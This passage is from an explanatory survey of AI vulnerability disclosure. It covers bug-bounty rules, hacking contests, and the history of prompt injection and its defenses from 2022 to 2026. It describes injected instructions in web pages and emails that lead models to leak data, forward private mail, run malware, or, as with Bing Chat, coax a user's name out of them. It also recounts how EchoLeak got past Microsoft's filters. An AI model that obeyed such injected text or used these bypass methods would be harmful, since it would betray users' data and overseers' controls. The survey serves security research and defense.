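For the vendors that mentioned AI, the researchers also compared archived versions of the rules and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025. The first came in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Three vendors made AI-related changes in 2021 and 2022, seven in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025.

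The clearest delay is for model extraction. Academic researchers published the first such attack in 2016, and about seven years passed before Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to state, in 2023, that they accepted reports of it. This gap isn't a class lag, because accepting reports of an attack doesn't make the attack harder. It also may not be the time until a vendor first dealt with such a report, since Proofpoint publicly responded to one in 2020.

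Piao and colleagues think vendors took up prompt injection much faster, but one of their main pieces of evidence is doubtful. They date a note on prompt injection by Asana, which makes project-management software, to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another, but the term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. The note is still on Asana's bounty page, without a date, and Asana probably added it later to an older page. The general claim may still be right, since many vendors began to mention AI flaws soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

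The study's most important limitation is that a vendor may accept a flaw under general terms that never mention AI. The company behind the coding tool Cursor had no AI-specific rules but patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on a user's computer. Another 49 vendors used bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which had added AI categories to their forms. A hacker could submit an AI flaw to these vendors but couldn't know in advance whether they would accept it.

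The researchers also couldn't observe private bounties and didn't study red teams, so a vendor that looked inactive might have been testing its models thoroughly in private. The study is good evidence that outsiders often lacked clear guidance, but it provides little evidence of how well vendors protected their products.

### Why vendors reject reports about models

The most common reason vendors gave for excluding an AI flaw was a lack of demonstrable impact, cited by eight of them. Seven called the problem expected behavior, and five said such flaws couldn't be reproduced reliably. Four accepted the risk as low, and two said they had no way to patch the flaw.

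Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them might be impossible. The first reason distinguishes jailbreaks from indirect prompt injection, where the victim is usually not the attacker. That reason is less convincing when the user wants help with a crime, since the harm then falls on someone outside the session.

OpenAI argued that problems with a model don't suit a bounty well because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". A bounty normally pays for each new flaw. If people can keep rewording the same jailbreak, a vendor could pay for thousands of reports without getting much closer to a general defense. But refusing the reports protects no one and may leave the vendor knowing less about which attacks people have found. Several vendors compromise by taking reports about models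 through a separate channel, usually without payment.

Another solution is to pay only for an attack that defeats a whole safeguard. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, in safeguards it hadn't yet released publicly. A successful report could lead to a change before attackers faced the system.

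OpenAI has also widened its rules since the study. On March 25, 2026, it opened a bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers prompt injections that hijack a victim's AI agent and make it take a harmful action or leak sensitive data, if the attack works at least half the time. General jailbreaks remain excluded, although OpenAI periodically runs private bounties for particular kinds of harm.

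OpenAI's 50% rule makes reports easier to check but excludes some attacks that could do real damage. If an attacker sent the same email to 1,000 people whose agents read it, an injection that worked 10% of the time would hijack about 100 agents but fall well below the threshold. OpenAI can still reward other flaws case by case if they could directly harm users and have a clear fix.

A successful bounty report, like a red team's findings, may never reach the public. Asana's bounty forbids researchers to publish what they find. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid for reports of flaws in AI agents without issuing a CVE or a public warning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*.

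### Legal protection for outside testers

A well-meaning tester and a criminal may at first do the same things to a system. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts getting around technical locks. A vendor's terms of use may also forbid testing that finds flaws.

Many vendors therefore include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Asana treats such research as authorized under the computer-crime law, promises not to sue over accidental violations made in good faith, and waives any terms of use that would interfere with the research. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that didn't. The vendors that mentioned AI also tended to have more detailed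 rules on nearly everything, so mentioning AI probably isn't the cause of the difference.

The case for legal protection is that a tester who fears a lawsuit may keep a flaw secret or publish it anonymously without warning the vendor. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called on AI developers to protect good-faith researchers from legal action and from losing their accounts. Losing an account can stop research on a model available only through the company's own service.

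Safe harbors protect only people who stay within the rules. This addresses any worry that attackers would pose as researchers to escape the consequences, but it leaves a gap in protection for people who study AI flaws. Asana authorizes tests only on the products it lists. If another vendor used similar wording and excluded jailbreaks, someone who studied jailbreaks in good faith might have no protection. Piao and colleagues counted safe-harbor clauses but didn't test whether they led to more reports.

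### Three kinds of contest

Contests give outsiders permission to attack a system for a limited time. In August 2023, about 2,200 people at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas tried to make eight language models misbehave. Each had 50 minutes at a computer and a choice of 21 challenges, and together they produced more than 17,000 conversations. This gave a large sample of what people try, but because the challenges were set in advance, participants were less likely to report a new kind of attack.

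*To Err Is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a more open-ended contest held the following August, in which 495 hackers tested OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Participants earned money by showing that the model's documentation needed to say more about its purpose, abilities or dangers. A panel from the institute's safety program judged the submissions and decided what to change.

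This avoids the argument about whether a model's bad answer is a vulnerability. The hacker only has to show that the documentation leaves out something users should know. But correcting the documentation doesn't change the model, so an attack could still work just as well afterward. The date of such a correction therefore shouldn't count as the date of an instance fix.

Pwn2Own, run by the Zero Day Initiative, is closer to a traditional hacking contest. Contestants must break into current versions of widely used products. The contest added an AI category at its Berlin event in 2025. Two of the flaws found that year received CVE numbers, one in the database software Redis and one in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets isolated programs use the company's chips. Both were ordinary software flaws in products that AI systems depend on.

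The 2026 event ran from May 14 to 16 and offered 13 AI targets, ten of which contestants actually attempted. They earned just under $1.3 million across all categories, with the largest prizes going to attacks on operating systems, browsers and similar software, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). These are some of the AI results:

| Product | Attempts | Result |
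|---|---|---|
| Cursor, a coding agent | 2 | Both succeeded |
| OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent | 5 | One failed and one used a known flaw |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent | 4 | Two used flaws already found in the contest |
| Nvidia's Container Toolkit | 3 | Two succeeded |
| Nvidia's Megatron Bridge, which converts models between formats | 4 | The last used a flaw already found |
| Oracle's Autonomous AI Database | 1 | Failed |

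The weaknesses in the coding agents came largely from the powerful developer tools the agents used. The agents also asked users to approve risks they might not be able to judge. The organizers withhold technical details until vendors have had time to respond, so the results don't show how many of these attacks involved prompt injection.

All the contest teams that Trend Micro's writer spoke to had used language models at some stage, and many had used coding agents to look for flaws. These tools produced many false alarms but could read large amounts of code much faster than a person.

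Half the teams that attacked Claude Code used flaws that other contestants had already found. If several teams can find the same flaw while preparing for one contest, criminals may well find it too. A vendor that keeps a report private while it works on a fix therefore can't assume that nobody else knows about the flaw.

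## 2022 to 2023: prompt injection is reported, named and extended

For about four months in 2022, OpenAI had a private report of prompt injection that most developers using its models did not know about. The startup Preamble found the attack in early May while testing the language model GPT-3. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) describes two of the first tests. In one, the testers told GPT-3 to ignore all previous commands and write a hateful story, which is closer to a jailbreak than to prompt injection. In the other, they gave it a list of sentences to label true or false, then added a line telling it to ignore its instructions and label one of the sentences false, which it did.

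Preamble called the attack "command injection" and wrote to OpenAI about it at 4:11 p.m. on May 3. OpenAI confirmed receipt at 4:41. The last entry in the log in Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) is from the next day, when Preamble sent more examples. Preamble kept its method secret because the attack was so simple and effective, and it applied for patents on ways to prevent it.

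### Four months from report to name

The attack became public on September 5, 2022, when *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* described it (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022). A researcher at Tufts University and seven people from Preamble wrote the paper. About a week later, Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples on Twitter. The British programmer Simon Willison gave the attack its present name on September 12 in a blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022).

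On September 15 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. People used prompt injection to make it reveal its instructions and threaten the president. Preamble published its correspondence with OpenAI a week later.

Longer studies followed that autumn. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) distinguished attacks meant to make the model do a different task from attacks meant to make it reveal the developer's instructions. In December, Jose Selvi of the security firm NCC Group wrote *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, a guide to the attack and possible defenses (Selvi, 2022).

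| Date in 2022 | Event | Days after Preamble's report |
|---|---|---|
| May 3 | Preamble reports the attack to OpenAI | 0 |
| September 5 | Branch and colleagues post their paper | 125 |
| September 12 | Willison names the attack | 132 |
| September 15 | Twitter users hijack the remote-work bot | 135 |
| September 22 | Preamble publishes its report | 142 |
| November 17 | Perez and Ribeiro post their paper | 198 |
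| December 5 | NCC Group publishes Selvi's guide | 216 |

There is no public record of OpenAI changing anything in the 132 days before Willison's post. Preamble's log lists no fix, and the examples in Selvi's guide still worked on text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that Branch and colleagues had tested. OpenAI acknowledged the report in half an hour but took at least seven months to patch the behavior. It may have been working on the problem privately, and confirming receipt of an email doesn't mean it agreed that the behavior was a flaw.

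Coordinated disclosure is supposed to give a vendor time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw, so there is less reason for it when nobody knows how to fix the flaw. Preamble's secrecy probably did little harm, though, because GPT-3 couldn't browse the web or send email in 2022, and an attacker could do little more than make it produce unwanted text. Earlier publication might have warned developers, but Willison's post didn't stop the recruitment startup from releasing its bot three days later.

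### Instructions and data in one stream

Goodside's best-known example attacks a simple translation program. The developer writes an instruction to translate the following text from English to French, and the program adds whatever the user types. Goodside typed an instruction to ignore those directions and translate the sentence as "Haha pwned!!" (hacker slang for having beaten someone). GPT-3 output "Haha pwned!!" He then added a warning to the developer's instruction that the text might contain tricks, and the attack still worked.

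Prompt injection works because the program joins the instruction and the user's text into one string before sending it to the model. GPT-3 predicts what comes next from everything in the string. A line break or quotation mark can indicate where the developer's part ends, but a user can type these too.

Selvi tried six versions of Goodside's sentence, and the four that worked all contained the word "translate". He suspected that the injected text had to relate somehow to the original task. But injected text didn't have to contain a command. If a program showed the model a few examples of a task instead of describing it, an attacker could add examples of a different task, and the model would continue the new pattern.

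That last result casts doubt on Preamble's claim that the attack became possible only after OpenAI began training models to follow instructions in early 2022. Preamble argues that a model that only continued text had nothing to override. But a model that continues patterns can also mistake the user's data for part of its task. Training models to follow instructions probably made attacks much easier, because an attacker could write an ordinary sentence instead of constructing examples.

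### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Willison compared the attack to SQL injection, a classic flaw in software that uses databases. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. Suppose a website takes the name a visitor types and puts it between quotation marks in a command that looks up customers. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the name early, and the database treats whatever they typed after it as part of the command. The visitor can use this to delete the whole customer table.

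The standard fix is a parameterized query. The programmer writes the command with a gap in it and supplies the name separately, so the database treats anything supplied for the gap as a name. If a visitor types a quotation mark and a command to delete the table, the database searches for a customer whose name is that text.

This works because SQL has a fixed grammar, so the database can identify the command without reading the name. A language model has no such step. It learned to follow instructions from examples, and any sentence in its input can affect its output. The data has to affect the output, or the model couldn't translate or summarize it. Developers want the model to use a text's content without obeying any commands in it, but nobody has found a way to guarantee this.

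Willison at first hoped that OpenAI would let developers send instructions and data separately. A reader pointed out that an OpenAI model for editing text already had separate inputs for the two, but that injections in the data input still worked. This was probably because the model processed both inputs together. In April 2023 Willison wrote that a true equivalent of the parameterized query looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the models of the time. Rehberger (2024) likewise wrote in *Trust No AI* that developers can get precise instructions for preventing SQL injection, but that none exist for prompt injection.

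Other early defenses had similar weaknesses. Goodside proposed putting the user's text inside a quoted data format, and another programmer soon got past it. Some people suggested asking a second model whether an injection had taken place. But the second model also has to read the suspicious text, which can contain an instruction to report that nothing happened.

Selvi recommended combining partial defenses, such as limiting the length of the user's text, rejecting answers that contain parts of the developer's instructions, and blocking users who keep trying. He thought the combination could make a harmful attack "nearly impossible", which was probably too optimistic for general-purpose assistants. Length limits and fixed formats suit a program that expects a phone number, but an assistant that summarizes documents has to accept long texts on any subject. He also advised companies that hadn't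 yet adopted such models to wait for a secure one, but many did not wait.

### Preamble's trusted and untrusted tokens

Preamble proposed separating instructions from data in the model's input by dividing tokens into trusted ones, for the developer's commands, and untrusted ones, for the user's data. The word "ignore" would then reach the model in one form if the developer wrote it and in another if a user did.

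In principle, this is closer to a parameterized query than quotation marks are. If the software labels each token according to its source, an attacker can't change the label through the text they enter. But the model would still have to learn to disregard commands in untrusted text while using the rest of it, and training usually makes a behavior more likely without guaranteeing it. Preamble's account gives no test results. Several later defenses also try to teach models which sources to obey.

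Another group tried training without such labels. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) describes experiments from 2022 in which prompt injections succeeded 31% of the time on GPT-3 models. Adversarial fine-tuning cut this to nearly zero for three smaller versions of GPT-3. Large models were more vulnerable than small ones. The study came out three years after the experiments, and by then other researchers had found limits to defenses of this kind.

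### Who deserves the credit?

The answer depends on whether the credit is for discovering the attack, publishing it, naming it or explaining it.

Preamble has the earliest dated evidence of discovery. But it sells AI security products, so it has a reason to promote its claim, and it released its correspondence only after the attack had become famous. The claim also has some support from the paper of September 5, in which Branch and colleagues already mentioned reporting the flaw to OpenAI, though they didn't say when. Selvi and Rehberger both credit Preamble, but they cite its own account and so add little independent evidence.

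The September paper also seems to have been the first publication. It appeared about a week before Goodside made the attack public, although Selvi wrote that the attack had stayed private until then. Goodside apparently found the attack independently, and Rehberger describes him as working in parallel. The Decoder, a technology news site, credited him with noticing the problem first, but Preamble had reported it to OpenAI four months earlier.

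The paper gives limited evidence. For GPT-3, it includes a single screenshot in which the false label was nearly 14 percentage points more likely than the correct one. It also reports 40 injections on each of three smaller models, with success rates of 42.5% for one and 67.5% for the other two. But those models fill in a missing word and aren't built to follow instructions, so the added sentence may have changed their answers simply by putting a different word nearby. The authors treated the attack as a kind of adversarial example and suspected a "larger, unexplained weakness in the model design".

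Willison named prompt injection and published the first clear explanation of it. Preamble says it saw the resemblance to SQL injection from the start, and its original term, "command injection", supports that claim. But Preamble hadn't published its explanation when Willison wrote his post, so developers couldn't yet act on it.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) was an academic precedent. Wallace, Feng and colleagues used gradients to find short strings of words that misled a language system when added to almost any input. Putting three unrelated words in front of positive film reviews reduced one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. In another test, a string added to a passage made a question-answering model give a planted answer to almost half of the "who" questions. The researchers noted that an attacker could edit a web page to control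 the answers of a search engine or home assistant.

Wallace and colleagues anticipated one way of delivering prompt injections more than three years before anyone demonstrated it with plain instructions. Their own attack used adversarial examples made of words, in strings that made little sense to a reader. Finding these strings required access to a model's internals, although some also worked on other models. A prompt injection can instead be an ordinary sentence that anyone could write, which is a large part of why it spread so quickly.

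University researchers played a small part in the discoveries of 2022. The September paper had one university author, and its statement of contributions credits the idea to the seven from Preamble. Perez and Ribeiro's paper is on the website of AE Studio, a company. Unlike adversarial examples and membership inference, where academics published the main attacks first, prompt injection came first from a startup and people experimenting on Twitter. Academics then showed how much further the attack could go.

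### Instructions from a stranger

In most of the 2022 examples, the attacker typed the injection into the program under attack. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker without access to the program could put the injection in a web page or email that the program would read. They called this indirect prompt injection. Its victim could be an ordinary user who had asked an innocent question.

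Five of the six authors were at Saarland University or the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, both in Germany. Two, including one of those five, listed the security company sequire technology as an affiliation. The work counts as academic. Others were probably close to the same idea, since some people had put instructions for Microsoft's Bing Chat on their personal web pages.

The abstract of the paper's first version, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), already described the danger of poisoned web pages. By May, a revised version included tests on Bing Chat, which then ran on OpenAI's newer model, GPT-4. Microsoft's Edge browser had a sidebar in which Bing Chat could read the page a user had open. The researchers hid instructions in a part of a page's code that browsers don't display. They opened the page from their own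 computer, so no other user could come across it.

In one test, the hidden text told Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without arousing suspicion, but left the method of persuasion up to it. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. When the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their own name. It then used the name they gave to persuade them to click a link.

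Other hidden instructions made Bing Chat summarize search results wrongly, avoid using The New York Times as a source, or deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it did not block similar text on a web page. Microsoft seems to have filtered only what users typed.

The researchers tested more dangerous attacks only on applications they had built themselves:

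- An email assistant read a message containing an injection and forwarded it to everyone in the user's address book, which could infect their assistants too.
- A chatbot saved part of an injection to its long-term memory. After a restart it behaved normally until the user asked about the previous conversation, and reading the saved note hijacked it again.

The second test used an early form of the attacks on assistants' memories that Tenable and Microsoft described in 2025 and 2026. The GPT-4 applications used OpenAI's chat format, which labels each message by its sender, but these labels did not stop the attacks. This isn't a fair test of Preamble's proposal, because the format doesn't give every token its own label.

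Greshake and colleagues showed that their attacks were possible but gave no success rates, though they said that many injections worked on the first attempt. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were much less reliable in large projects. The researchers told OpenAI and Microsoft about their findings but reported neither the dates nor the companies' replies, so it is impossible to calculate how long either company took to respond.

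### First place on the OWASP list

Security organizations took up the problem within months. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a community best known for its list of the ten main risks in web software. On May 23, 2023, OWASP (2023) announced a similar list for applications built on language models. The July 1 draft put prompt injection first, described its direct and indirect forms, and cited Greshake and colleagues. OWASP released version 1.0 on August 1, 330 days after the September 2022 paper and less than six months after the paper on indirect injection.

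Experts ranked the risks by judgment rather than by counting attacks. According to O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, project leader Steve Wilson had collected research papers and blog posts, used ChatGPT to summarize them, and asked it to draft a list in the style of OWASP's existing one. Prompt injection was first in the earliest published draft, ReversingLabs reported in *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk*. More than 100 people then worked on the list. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, a core contributor said prompt injection came first because developers would face it whatever model they used and however they used it.

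Being on the list didn't make the attack any harder, so August 2023 isn't the date of a class mitigation. But the July draft advised developers to give the model as few privileges as possible, keep untrusted content separate from the user's prompt, and require the user's approval before the model changed anything. Most of this advice limits the damage from a successful injection instead of preventing one. Prompt injection is still first in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

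## 2024 to 2026: prompt injection in agents and the partial fixes

Prompt injection became much more serious when developers turned language models into agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. Anyone who hijacks an agent can use its tools. By October 2024 Anthropic's Claude could operate a computer, and that month Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, used text on a web page to make it download and run malware. Rehberger reported in *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025) that Anthropic took no action because its disclaimer already warned of such risks.

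Stealing data this way requires three things, which Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Suppose an assistant can read someone's tax return and email, and its answers can include pictures from any web address. A stranger sends an email telling the assistant to add a picture whose address contains the person's income. When the app loads the picture, it sends that address, including the income, to the stranger's server. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but not every kind of harm. If an agent can delete files, an attacker can cause damage just by getting it to read malicious text.

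### EchoLeak, from report to fix

In January 2025 the startup Aim Security found an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, it could put confidential information into an image address, and the app would send it out without the employee clicking anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

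Microsoft had anticipated attacks like this. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the email got past three protections:

| Microsoft's protection | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for prompt injections | The email read like an ordinary request to its human recipient |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | It missed links written in a less common format |
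| A list of approved sources for images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch content from any address |

Aim reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft in January. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Reddy and Gujral date the working fix to May, which is 90 to 150 days after Aim's report. Aim published on June 11.

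Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that the delay was very long for such a flaw. He blamed the flaw's novelty, saying it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. But the delay may not have been unusual, since the typical wait in the Zero Day Initiative's sample of ordinary software flaws was 96 to 119 days.

Microsoft's changes reportedly included removing the overlooked link format from outside emails and letting customers exclude those emails from some of Copilot's work. The first change closes one route, while the second removes the untrusted text but also prevents Copilot from using what clients or suppliers have sent.

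### Twenty-nine posts in one month

In August 2025 Rehberger published 29 posts about flaws in AI products on his blog, Embrace The Red. Most covered coding agents, which write and run software for programmers. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists all the posts, including those on ChatGPT, Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Jules. Most of the attacks used prompt injection, though at least one flaw was an ordinary programming error. Rehberger found that the same injected text often worked on several agents.

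These five cases have usable dates:

| Product | What an injection could do | Reported | Fixed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Leak secrets from a programmer's computer | May 26, 2025 | June 6, 2025 | 11 days |
| Amazon Q Developer | Run commands on a programmer's computer | July 5, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | 12 days |
| GitHub Copilot | Turn off approvals, then run commands | June 29, 2025 | August 12, 2025 | 44 days |
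| Devin | Run malware on the agent's machine | April 6, 2025 | No reply about a fix by August 6, 2025 | At least 122 days |
| Google's Gemini models | Give orders in invisible characters | February 2024 | Still open in December 2025 | At least 21 months |

Claude Code asked for permission before running most commands, but Anthropic had exempted a few that looked harmless. Four of those could send data to an outside server, and Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* says Rehberger proposed removing their exemption. GitHub Copilot could edit a project's settings without asking, including the setting that turned off approvals. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Microsoft said it was already tracking that problem, and two other researchers had also reported it. Microsoft therefore probably knew about it for more than 44 days before fixing it.

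Cognition, which makes Devin, acknowledged Rehberger's report within days but didn't answer later questions about a fix, according to Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*. Amazon fixed its flaw quickly but didn't publish an advisory until October 7, 82 days later. Like the Cylance bypass of 2019, the flaw has no CVE number.

Five cases are too few to show the typical wait. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed the first 15 days of posts and found that vendors had left many flaws unfixed for 90 or 120 days. He thought most of these flaws couldn't be fixed without making the tool much less useful. That fits the table fairly well. Having to approve a few more commands is a small inconvenience for a programmer using Claude Code or Amazon Q, but people use Devin so that they don't have to watch it work.

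Vendors responded just as unevenly to other researchers' reports that summer. Cursor patched a flaw the day after Aim Security reported it on July 7, according to CyberScoop. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) records no reply from Windsurf in the 77 days before publication. A third flaw let attackers hide an injection in a file's name. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* says the vendor declined to fix it because it expected an existing feature, Workspace Trust, to prevent the attack. By December, The Hacker News (2025) was reporting some 30 flaws across AI coding tools.

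### Sixty-seven vendors and no fixes

The largest disclosure effort concerned agents that manage email. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested 63 such applications and four frameworks for building them. A later revision of the paper covers newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Their attack email imitates an error report from the mail system and presents the attacker's goal, such as forwarding private messages, as the repair. This avoids giving the agent an order that conflicts with the user's request. In its written reasoning for all 353 successful trials, the agent treated the error as real and the repair as something to finish before the user's task.

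In 480 controlled trials with six models, the fake errors succeeded 74% of the time. Older attacks that simply gave orders succeeded in 5% to 8% of trials. The researchers then tried the fake errors on the 63 applications, using invented private emails and their own accounts. They hijacked every application with every model, and the first success took about two attempts on average.

They notified 67 vendors:

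| Vendors | Notified | Acknowledged the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 4 | 4 |
| Email applications | 63 | 18 |
| Total | 67 | 22 |

The reports led to 16 CVEs, but the flaws were still unfixed when the researchers published this version of the paper. They withheld the CVE numbers to avoid pointing attackers to vulnerable products. They didn't say when they notified the vendors, so we can't calculate how long the vendors had known about the flaws. Two thirds of the vendors hadn't acknowledged the problem, which suggests that much of the delay comes before engineering work starts.

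### Teaching models whom to obey

One defense against prompt injection as a whole is to train models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI described its version, the instruction hierarchy, in an April 2024 paper. Its first author, Eric Wallace, had led the 2019 study of trigger words before joining OpenAI. The developer's instructions rank highest, then the user's, then any text from a web page or another tool. Training rewards the model for ignoring lower-ranked text that conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction.

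In its paper, OpenAI reported a 63% improvement in resisting attempts to extract the developer's instructions. In July 2024 the company released GPT-4o mini, which it called the first model to use the method. The email study gives some indirect evidence that such training helps, since plain orders rarely worked on the newer models. But those models differ from the 2022 ones in many other ways, and the fake errors succeeded because they didn't look like competing orders.

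In August 2025 Anthropic reported that prompt injection attacks on its Claude browser extension succeeded 23.6% of the time without new protections and 11.2% with them. That November it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 using a browser with further protections, against an attacker that adapted its attempts, and warned that this was still a meaningful risk. The two tests differed, so the figures don't form a clean trend, and Anthropic has since replaced those models.

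Low attack success rates can still be dangerous because sending another email costs almost nothing. If each email had an independent 1% chance of hijacking an agent, the probability that at least one of 100 emails would succeed would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### Marking, filtering and asking the user

Microsoft researchers proposed another defense, spotlighting, in March 2024. In one version, the developer puts a special character between the words of an untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked that way. An attacker can't end the marked section early by typing a quotation mark, as they could with the defenses of 2022. In Microsoft's tests, spotlighting reduced the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. By July 2025 the company said it was using the technique in its products.

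A filter tries to detect an injection before the model acts on it. EchoLeak had to get past one that Microsoft was running in Copilot by January 2025. A filter can easily block common wording, but an attacker can keep rephrasing the injection.

Wu and colleagues tested marking, filtering and several stricter defenses against their fake errors, with 480 trials for each:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded |
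|---|---|
| None | 73.5% |
| Marking the words of untrusted text | 72.9% |
| Asking a language model to detect injections (two versions) | 70.2% and 71.0% |
| Checking whether the agent's actions fit the user's task | 37.5% |
| Limiting which tools the agent may use for each task | 26.7% |
| Checking the claimed error with the mail server, then checking the action | 0% |

Marking barely helped here because the model could classify the email as untrusted and still rely on its false claim. Defenses that checked the agent's actions did better. The perfect score in the last row calls for some caution because the researchers designed that defense for this attack. The defense would not stop an injection that makes no claim about the mailbox.

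More generally, attackers who adapt to a defense have defeated many of the defenses that researchers have published.

With user confirmation, a person must approve risky actions, and the model itself is unchanged. Claude Code already required confirmation when Rehberger reported its flaw in May 2025. AWS (2025) fixed Amazon Q the same way, requiring confirmation for one group of commands on July 17 and for another on July 29. The protection depends on which actions need approval and whether the person reads the request. HiddenLayer's attack on Windsurf worked even with automatic execution turned off.

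Users can also turn the protection off. In July 2026 Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold rated this flaw critical if the user had chosen the "Act without asking" mode, because Claude then read the email silently. The attack forged a click instead of injecting text, but that mode makes prompt injection more dangerous for the same reason.

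Nobody has published a general rate for how often user confirmation stops prompt injection, and it would be hard to measure because people's attention varies. Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, still considers confirmation necessary. According to The Stack, he could reliably trick even Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model in his tests.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

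In March 2025 researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design that comes closer to the parameterized queries that prevent SQL injection. It splits the work into three parts:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values for the program, such as a date or an address.
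3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks it against security rules before every action.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the client named in some meeting notes. An injection in the notes can't add a step that deletes files, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the notes. The injection could still supply a false address. A rule could stop this by requiring the user's approval before the agent sends a private document to an address taken from untrusted text.

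CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee on AgentDojo, a standard collection of simulated agent tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. But someone has to write the rules. The guarantee also covers only the agent's actions, not the accuracy of its output, so a false statement in an email can still end up in a summary. And the design doesn't suit requests such as "do whatever this email asks", where the untrusted text has to determine the steps.

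### Four years after the first report

The next table gives the time from May 3, 2022, when Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI, to each defense. Most of the dates show only that a defense was in use by then, so those intervals are upper limits.

| Defense | Date used | Time since Preamble's report |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking instructions by source | Release of GPT-4o mini, July 18, 2024 | 2 years and 2 months |
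| Filters | In Copilot by January 2025 | At most 2 years and 9 months |
| User confirmation | In Claude Code by May 26, 2025 | At most 3 years and 1 month |
| Marking untrusted text | In Microsoft products by July 2025 | At most 3 years and 3 months |
| Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions | Publication of CaMeL, March 2025 | 2 years and 10 months, to a research prototype |

The class lag, counted from the first publication on September 5, 2022, is at most 1 year and 10 months if training GPT-4o mini to rank instructions counts as a class mitigation. That is a generous reading, because there is no evidence that ranking instructions does much against an email that presents the attacker's goal as a repair. On a strict reading, there was still no class mitigation in December 2026, 4 years and 3 months after the first publication.

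### When more attacks make worse training

Developers also harden agents by training them on successful attacks. A language model acting as an automated red team writes thousands of injections, and the developer trains the agent to ignore them and finish the user's task. A red team that finds more attacks should presumably produce a safer agent.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested that assumption on two small open models. The researchers ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on each model, then trained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks. PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models (7,132 versus 4,282 on Qwen3-4B).

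The researchers then tried three unfamiliar attacks on each trained agent. The table gives how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. "Reinforcement learning" here means rewarding the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, and "imitation" means training it to copy the actions the original model took when there was no injection.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's smaller set | Trained on PISmith's larger set |
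|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

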